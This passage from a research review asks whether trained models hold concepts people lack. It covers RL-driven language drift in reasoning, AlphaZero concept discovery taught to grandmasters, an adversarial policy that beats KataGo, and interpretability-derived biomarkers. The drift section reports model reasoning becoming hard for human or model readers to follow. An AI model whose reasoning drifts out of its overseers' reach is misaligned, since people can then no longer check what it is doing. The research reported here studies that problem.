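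Scores also depend on which task researchers use. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that one set of similarity judgements from GPT-3 explained 69% to 82% of the variance in human results from three different tasks, but less than half of the variance in some of GPT-3's own results. People were more consistent from task to task. GPT-3 is several generations old, but the comparison is a good reason to use more than one task.

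A high score, like a successful probe, shows that a model has information about the distinctions people draw among the objects tested, but not that it uses those distinctions in its computations. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the relevant features.

### What happens when training only rewards the answer?

Many language models are now trained further with a form of reinforcement learning in which they write out their reasoning and receive a reward if the final answer is correct. In the simplest version, nothing rewards the model for reasoning in ordinary language, so the argument from text prediction no longer applies in the same way.

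The reasoning does sometimes become strange. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several reports of this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, switched between English and Chinese, and penalising the switching made its reasoning easier to read but its answers worse. The evaluation group METR found the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's reasoning. Jose (2025) found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced the models' performance, so the passages seem to be useful. Language switching alone is not a sign of new concepts, since bilingual people do it too.

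Sullivan and Koller define a model's drift as its average divergence from human language:

drift = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where P is the probability that people would write reasoning z and answer y, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers every possible pair. They prove that training on correct answers alone puts no upper limit on drift, while training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. This matches intuition, since a model could reason in any code at all and still earn the full reward.

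Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure counts confidence as drift, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one 90% of the time. The drift in the answer alone is about 0.37 if the model is right 99.9% of the time and about 1.06 if it is right 99.9999% of the time. It grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even if the model always explains itself in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept people's faulty reasoning and still gave correct answers would have to mean something different by that reasoning. That seems right for such problems, but the theorem also covers problems people usually get right.

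Their experiments are more informative about what happens in practice. They trained three small models on school-level maths problems, either by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, or by imitation of written solutions. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly solve the problems beforehand, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen, which could already solve many of them, there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation were, which suggests that each run changed the reasoning in a different way.

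This supports their view that drift arises when a model has to discover a new skill. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the readers were also small language models, and imitation is a hard baseline to match because it teaches a model to write clear solutions.

Strange wording doesn't have to mean strange concepts. A doctor's shorthand is hard to read, but the ideas behind it are ordinary medicine. To tell the difference, researchers have compared models' features before and after training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from one shared dictionary. Each latent has a separate direction for each model, and the relative sizes of the two show where it belongs:

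size in trained model / (size in original model + size in trained model)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the latent equally, and a value near 1 means the latent is almost unique to the trained model. Shi and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the same maths data, with either reinforcement learning or imitation of another model's reasoning. In both cases, most latents were near 0.5. Imitation added many latents that were nearly unique to the trained model, but reinforcement learning added very few.

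They also found that, on questions only the trained model got right, a small set of features (50 in one model and 16 in the other) was more active after reinforcement learning. Strengthening these features in the original models let them answer 12% to 56% of such questions correctly. The original models had got all of these questions wrong, so no change could have lowered their score, and guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The larger gains are therefore more convincing.

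Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of step in each reasoning model, such as checking a result, and found directions that prompt the original model, from which the reasoning model was trained, to take each kind of step. They then combined the two models, with the reasoning model deciding when to apply the directions and the original model writing the text. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the combination closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores while changing only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate another model, it closed about 11%. Random directions made performance worse. The reasoning model contributed a lot by choosing when to apply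 the directions, but that fits their conclusion.

Neither result rules out new features. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also finds that a reasoning model shares most of its features with the model it was built from, but that some are unique to the reasoning model. Changing certain features had effects that are easy to describe in words, making the model wrap up its answer or keep reasoning for longer.

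The two lines of evidence also come largely from different models. Venhoff and colleagues' reinforcement learning comparison used only models built on Qwen, the family in which Sullivan and Koller found almost no drift. The main models in Shi and colleagues' study were also built on Qwen, although the same pattern appeared in a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions. A crosscoder trained on Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma models, before and after reinforcement learning, would be a better test. If nearly all the features were shared, the models would probably be using new wording for old concepts. If many were new, researchers could check whether those features are active in the passages that other models can't follow.

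## Did AlphaZero learn chess concepts that people lacked?

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore lines of play before the program moves. Researchers have looked in the network for human chess concepts and for unfamiliar ones that players might be able to learn.

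### Human concepts without human games

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) started from a list of human concepts. Some came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each layer, using positions from human games, and repeated this for versions of the network from different stages of training.

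The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. In many cases, probes trained on the raw board or on the untrained network did poorly, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute something related to these concepts. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. McGrath and colleagues also used only the difference in pieces to predict the network's estimate of who would win. After about 128,000 steps, the piece values that gave the best predictions were close to the ones beginners learn, where a queen is worth nine pawns.

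This supports the view that good learners converge on similar concepts, although the rules of chess make convergence more likely. For example, a queen can reach far more squares than a knight, so any strong player has to value the queen more.

The match isn't exact, either, because AlphaZero and Stockfish assess White's advantage slightly differently. One probe used AlphaZero's activations to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated too highly for White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the capture. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to, because a separate part of the engine searches through exchanges.

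Separate training runs also led to different move preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two more strongly favoured the second reply. Yet in the longer first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that concepts developed in much the same way in a second run. Networks can evidently share basic concepts and still favour different moves when the moves are equally good.

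For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers, and for some it later fell. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into factors without a list of concepts, and they couldn't explain most of the factors in the later layers. Any concepts that people lack would probably be in those layers.

### From a disagreement to a direction

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began their search for such concepts by comparing two versions of AlphaZero. One was 75 points stronger on Elo, chess's rating scale, and would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The researchers kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves, since whatever the program learned late in training probably matters there.

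In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers look for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. So v has to score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step, while using as few non-zero entries as possible. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would meet these conditions, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two scores.

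Suppose activations had three entries and the minimum gap were 1. After one move, the activation is (3, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) in the rejected line. After two moves, the activations are (4, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 2), respectively. The best solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the chosen line 1.5 against 0.5 after one move and 2 against 1 after two. This v uses only the first entry, so it captures whatever that entry represents.

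A real layer has up to 16,384 entries, so many vectors would fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore added more rejected lines, including some that follow the chosen line for a move or two before leaving it. Each one adds conditions that rule out more vectors. The researchers ignored comparisons where AlphaZero rated the two lines about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

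A vector found this way might describe only one position, so the researchers searched for other positions where the same vector scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. These positions became the concept's examples, and each works as a chess puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was the latest version from earlier in AlphaZero's training that agreed with the fully trained program on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it to copy the fully trained program's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

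The students learned much faster from the concept's puzzles. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. However, students trained on a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so they probably learned some general chess skill from the puzzles.

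Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games to judge whether a concept was new to people. They ran 17,184 positions from each group of games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

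| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, which helps choose the move. The researchers took this as a sign that these layers might contain concepts absent from human games, so they searched there.

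The second filter applied the same idea to individual concepts. It rebuilds a concept's vector from k directions found in human games, then from k directions found in AlphaZero's games, and compares the squared errors:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

Suppose a concept's vector is (3, 4) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (3, 0), with an error of 4² = 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the closest match is (0, 4), with an error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, so the direction from AlphaZero's games fits the concept better than the human one. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

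Both comparisons measure what people play, not everything they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate during a game, and its vector would still look new. AlphaZero's games might also cover more directions simply because they reach unusual positions. Schut and colleagues point out that the input ranks are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence against that explanation. The input mostly records which piece is on which square, so its rank is a poor measure of how varied the combinations of pieces are.

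### Four grandmasters

The researchers tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

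In 2023, Schut and colleagues reported the scores as percentages. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Three players worked on three concepts and the fourth on four, so each percentage is based on 12 or 16 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
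| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The 2025 version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points listed beside it fits 7 out of 16, an improvement of one puzzle.

Luck alone could produce most of these changes. A player with a steady 35% chance of solving each puzzle would typically score about two puzzles higher or lower on one set of 12 than on another. Only the first grandmaster's gain of five stands out by itself, so the evidence that the grandmasters learned depends mostly on their combined result.

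Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The average is correct (11/13 = 0.85), but the standard error looks too small. With that mix of gains and losses, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32, putting the average gain less than three standard errors above zero rather than seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published standard error would make it.

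### A bishop that takes two moves to go one

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves White's inactive bishop to e3, a natural choice that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

White has used an extra move, but Black has also used one to push the pawn. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king.

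The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight away, which uncovers a bishop's attack on the queen. White could save the queen but gives it up to take the knight. White ends up with a knight and a bishop, worth six points by the usual count, for a queen worth nine. White has no immediate checkmate and continues bringing out pieces. According to AlphaZero's analysis, White is better with the pawn on h6, but without that pawn move the same sacrifice would lose.

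A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the second one useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by moving pieces to better squares. They admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the examples have in common. They built a graph of how the concept's vector relates to known ones and found links to "space", meaning control of territory, and to recapturing pieces. Those links connect the concept to familiar ideas, but a player couldn't tell from them when to use it.

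### Did the players learn these concepts or something more general?

The study had no control group, so the higher scores could have other explanations. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might learn to distrust the natural move and look for something odd. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that world champions already look for unusual ideas routinely. Practice with the format could also have raised scores, and the later puzzles might have been easier by chance.

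Since each player studied different concepts, the researchers could run a control with the same world champions by giving each one some final puzzles from a concept that only another player had studied. If the players improved as much on these puzzles as on those from their own concepts, they had probably learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. If they improved only on the concepts they had studied, the evidence that they had learned those specific concepts would be much stronger.

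The failures that Kim mentions are also less informative because the sets differed. Each failure involves only one player and four new puzzles, and another grandmaster might have learned the same concept easily.

AlphaZero also supplied the answers, so a higher score means that a player became better at predicting its moves. This is a reasonable test of whether the player learned AlphaZero's concept, but less direct evidence that they became better at chess, because people play against other people. An opponent who is short of time may be easier to beat with a simpler plan. Schut and colleagues similarly note that AlphaZero learned to play the best moves, not to exploit a tired opponent.

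It is also unclear whether the concepts were new. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, sacrifice a queen or switch an attack from one side of the board to the other. The grandmasters were surprised to see these ideas combined in positions where a player following human principles would do something else. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than human players do, and switches between the two sides of the board more readily. Their definition of superhuman knowledge explicitly includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. The study supports their claim fairly well under that definition, but not under a stricter one that requires an idea players couldn't build from those they already have.

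Researchers could test whether these are teachable concepts or merely compounds by giving some players a written description and others the examples. Schut and colleagues doubt that a description would be enough, and they chose examples partly to avoid needing one. They have published the puzzles but can't release AlphaZero's code or the players' individual answers. Other groups could still try the method on Lc0, an open-source program with the same design that also plays at the highest level.

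### Do human concepts fade in the deeper layers?

McGrath and colleagues found that probes for human concepts often stop improving in AlphaZero's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that probe accuracy fell in a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but dropped to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The training examples were balanced, so 50% is probably close to guessing.

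Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do and that the deeper ones drift towards "alien" representations. But the deeper layers may instead lose human concepts because the network no longer needs them. Someone who has added 36 and 59 can write down 95 and forget both numbers. Similarly, once a knight outpost has influenced the choice of move, the last few layers only need to keep the move. McGrath and colleagues explain in the longer version of their paper that a layer can lose information about the input but cannot create it, so some loss is unsurprising in a network that has to turn a whole board into one decision.

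The information might also have moved to other tokens. A transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, and two of the three probes read only the token used to predict the move. The third reads all of them, but it performed worse, reaching only about 57% to 67% at its best on ordinary chess, so it is a poor check on whether the concepts are still present at other tokens.

Researchers could test the simpler explanation, that the deep layers just prepare the network's output, by probing them for the chosen move and its immediate consequences. If the probes explained most of the activations, that would support the simpler explanation. If large parts of the activations still affected the move but matched neither moves nor known concepts, it would be more plausible that AlphaZero uses concepts people lack. The drop in probe accuracy on six human concepts can't distinguish the two explanations,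 because it doesn't show what replaced those concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Memorised openings are useless there, but ideas such as the outpost still apply. With the most accurate probe, recognition of knight outposts fell from about 84% to 72%. They take this to mean that the network memorised patterns and didn't learn the abstract idea. However, the probe was trained only on ordinary chess, which could explain part of the drop. Training on Chess960 alone didn't solve this, but the training set had only 40 positions per concept, very few for a probe with 1,024 inputs.

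### Go players and the ideas of machines

Go offers better evidence on whether people adopt a machine's ideas, because professionals have had years to study them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who worked on AlphaGo, including David Silver's explanation of move 37. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

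Go players already knew what a shoulder hit was and what a stone on the fifth line could do, but they followed a rule of thumb against combining the two. Move 37 therefore resembles the chess puzzles, where a familiar idea works in a place that human principles rule out.

Silver says that players now consider a move like move 37 reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. This seems to conflict with Kim's view that players can explain the move but can't generalise it. Both could be partly right if players now consider fifth-line shoulder hits more often without knowing when they work. Researchers could test this by showing professionals new positions and asking them where the move is good.

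Go players have spent centuries refining *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study and use the new ones. This fits the last part of Olah's curve, in which a system passes through human concepts and goes beyond them, although these new ideas soon became familiar to people.

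Professional Go players also made clearly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. Shin and colleagues (2023) found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using such a program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and were more likely to be good. Some of this could be memorisation, since a player can copy an opening from a program without understanding it. Improvement in unfamiliar positions later in the game would be better evidence that players had learned new concepts.

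Superhuman programs can also lack something that people find easy. In Go, you capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program was poor at Go overall, but it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer's help.

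A person who knows the capture rule can see that a ring of stones is in danger just as a line would be. KataGo handles captures extremely well in ordinary games, so it must have something close to this concept. But its version apparently fails for rings, which rarely come up, and millions of self-play games hadn't exposed the difference.

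## Has reading the inside of a trained model produced new science?

In science, as in chess, reading a discovery out of a model takes more than accurate predictions. Researchers have to find a feature inside the model, turn it into a statement people can understand, show that the statement is new, and test it on data they didn't use to find it. Researchers haven't completed the second step for the networks that infer a patient's race from an X-ray, because nobody can yet say what most of the cue is.

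Scientific discoveries can involve only familiar concepts. For example, people already knew about smoking and lung cancer, but finding that one causes the other was a major discovery. So a model could teach people a lot of science without giving them any new concepts, and most cases so far are of this type.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

When cells die, pieces of their DNA end up in the blood. Prima Mente, a company that works on brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on these fragments and on DNA taken directly from cells. According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the largest version has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token stands for one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses.

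Prima Mente added a classifier to Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease. Pleiades turns each fragment into a vector. The classifier merges the vectors from each region of the genome into one, then merges the regional vectors into a single vector for the patient. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and they were similar in age and sex to those who didn't.

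Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, then looked for the signal behind the predictions. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes the search. Probes on the last layer of Pleiades could recover a fragment's length and methylation, but were worse at recovering where in the genome it came from. A probe can't show what information the classifier uses, so the team also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer. They used gradient attribution to estimate each latent's contribution from how the prediction would respond to a small change in that latent. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

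This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most. They also found that the vectors for fragments of different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve, much like the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. They looked for places where the curve bends unusually, which might show that the model represents some lengths more precisely. Two lengths are of biological interest because about 147 letters of DNA wrap around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packs DNA into a cell, and 167 letters cover the spool plus a short linker. But Goodfire describes the bending near 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the curve's shape is weak evidence that the model treats these lengths specially.

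The team then built a much simpler classifier that uses only fragment length. They calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people, enough that many would match the diagnoses by chance. To reduce this problem, the team redrew the training sample at random 100 times and kept the eleven measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of the redraws. The classifier combines these in a weighted sum.

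The team tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the Oxford group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They measured performance with the AUROC, the area under the curve used earlier for eye photographs. If every patient is paired with every healthy person, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient gets the higher score. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them.

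| Information used | AUROC in the new cohort | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Length probably carries some signal, since the bottom of its interval is slightly above 0.5. The claim that it generalises better than methylation is less certain, because the intervals overlap a lot and 25 people are too few to confirm a difference of this size. The gain from combining all three is even smaller.

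The simple classifier also may not do what Pleiades does. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*, a newsletter summary, reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for the full model, close to the simple classifier's. But two classifiers with the same AUROC can misclassify different patients. Comparing their scores person by person would better test whether length explains the original model's decisions.

### How new is the link between length and Alzheimer's?

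Researchers already used the length of DNA fragments to detect cancer. Goodfire claims only that nobody had systematically applied this method to Alzheimer's disease. That is roughly right, but the basic idea was in print more than five years earlier. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* describes a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and colleagues, who compared DNA fragments from Alzheimer's patients and healthy older people. The total amount of DNA was similar, but the patients had significantly less at two typical fragment lengths, around 166 and 500 letters. In August 2025, another review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, suggested that such differences might help with diagnosis.

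*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2025 study of 35 patients and 35 controls, reports median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 letters, a gap that could easily be chance. This narrows the Pleiades claim but doesn't directly contradict it, because an overall median can hide changes in particular regions or in the share of very short fragments. The new finding seems to be that length patterns in selected parts of the genome may identify Alzheimer's patients in a second cohort.

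Other brain conditions had also received some attention. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied 48 people with a recent stroke and 20 healthy people, and a poster by Heuer (2024) examined fragment lengths as part of a possible blood test for the motor neuron disease ALS. But *Cell free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver disease* (Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues, 2026) described this kind of analysis as largely unexplored outside cancer.

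A researcher who knew the cancer work could have tried fragment length without Pleiades, but this team would have started with methylation if the latents had not led them elsewhere. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", meaning that researchers use the model to decide which of many possible signals to test first. This is more modest than finding something nobody had thought of, but it could still be valuable when there are thousands of candidates and limited laboratory time.

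### Disease, age or breakfast?

Looking inside a model shows what its predictions depend on, but not why that feature is associated with the disease. Fragment length also varies for many other reasons. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covers 1,446 people, found that the distribution of fragment sizes changes with age. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics* describes a study in which the share of short fragments rose within half an hour of eating and had fallen after two hours. If the patients in a study tend to give blood after breakfast and the healthy volunteers before it, a classifier based on length could appear accurate for reasons unrelated to the brain.

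Matching the Oxford groups for age addresses one of these worries in the training data. The second cohort helps with the rest, because a quirk of one clinic's routine is less likely to appear in another. The age difference between the two cohorts should, if anything, make the test harder, unless patients and healthy people within OPTIMA also differ in age.

The signal may not be specific to Alzheimer's either. *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients* found that people with blood clots in their veins and people with certain autoimmune diseases have fragment patterns similar to those of cancer patients. Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, no better than guessing, which counts against the signal being a general sign of brain disease. A harder and more useful test would include people with other forms of dementia and people with vascular disease, which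 is common at the same ages.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents it as a customer story and lists the services Goodfire provided, but also says that experimental validation is still under way. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this was perhaps the first case of learning something new from a model by studying it. He also called it a pilot study.

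The outside coverage doesn't test the claim on new patients. Decoding Bio summarises the work favourably. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, repeats the description of fragment patterns as a new class of biomarker and quotes Prima Mente's co-founder. It also reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 UK sites, which might eventually supply enough people for a proper test. Until somebody runs one, ideally a group that sells neither the model nor the tools, the Alzheimer's result is a promising, clearly stated lead with little evidence for it.

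### Missing entries in protein and genome databases

In biology, some features have pointed to gaps in what people had recorded. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns about proteins by filling in hidden parts of their sequences. They compared each latent with biologists' labels for parts of proteins in Swiss-Prot, a large database. Up to 2,548 latents in a single layer matched a known label well, compared with at most 46 neurons.

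One latent responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, did list the pattern for that protein, so the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete and the activation was not a mistake like the "coff" feature's response to coffins.

The confirmation is convincing, but the discovery was small because the missing fact was already in InterPro. A latent that matched nothing in any database would be more interesting and much harder to check. Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions for latents without a matching label, which biologists would still have to test.

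Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, has produced a similar lead. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. In *E. coli*, the feature is active on known prophages and also on a region that is not annotated as a prophage but contains genes typical of viruses. Other features mark the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't. They also work on the woolly mammoth genome, which wasn't in the training data.

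The result for the mammoth is good evidence that those features are general, and the unlabelled region is a reasonable place to look for an old virus. But biologists already had the concepts. If they confirm the prophage, they will have learned a new fact about *E. coli*, and the feature will have saved them some searching.

### A pattern next to fat that pathologists learned to see

A case from cancer research comes closer to a new concept. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network at Google on 3,652 cases to predict survival from microscope images of tumours. Its AUROC for five-year survival was about 0.7 on two further sets of patients. The properties that doctors normally record, such as how far the tumour has spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores, so it was evidently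 using something else in the images.

To find out what the first network's scores were based on, the researchers cut the images into small patches and sorted them into groups using a second network that measures how similar images are. The amounts of each group in a patient's images explained 73–80% of the variation in the scores. The group most strongly linked to a poor predicted outcome showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells right next to fat. After seeing examples, people could identify such patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

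In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues then had two pathologists look for the pattern in images from 258 new patients with colon cancer. They found it in 120. Adjusted for cancer stage, the death rate among those 120 was about 1.55 times as high as among the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25).

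This case comes closest to meeting the full standard. People can describe the pattern, learn it and use it on patients who weren't part of the original study, without the network's help. The second study's interval only just excludes no effect, but its sample is ten times the size of the OPTIMA cohort. The evidence is weakest on the first requirement. The groups came from the image-similarity network, so the researchers showed that the pattern is associated with the survival network's scores, but not that the survival network contains a feature for it.

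Whether the pattern counts as new depends on how finely you divide concepts. Pathologists already knew that tumours invade fat and that clusters of poorly developed tumour cells are a bad sign, but the combination had no standard name or role in predicting survival. At about the same time, German pathologists described a closely related sign, direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells, and named it SARIFA. People looking at the same slides could therefore have found the machine-derived pattern. It began as an unnamed group of image patches and turned out to be a combination of known concepts that a short phrase describes fairly well. It also has an advantage over the grandmasters' chess puzzles, because its value can be tested against patients' survival rather than against the model itself.

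### Formulas from physics networks

In physics, researchers have tried to extract a whole formula from a network. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks on simulated particles that attract or repel one another. Each network computed a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles, then added up the messages each particle received to predict how that particle would move. Training pushed the networks to use as few numbers per message as possible.

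The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the messages, searching through formulas built from simple operations for one that was both short and accurate. In the simulations, the messages were rotated or stretched versions of the real forces, and the search recovered the force laws used to generate the data. Later, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of positions for the Sun, planets and large moons to recover Newton's law of gravity and estimate the bodies' masses.

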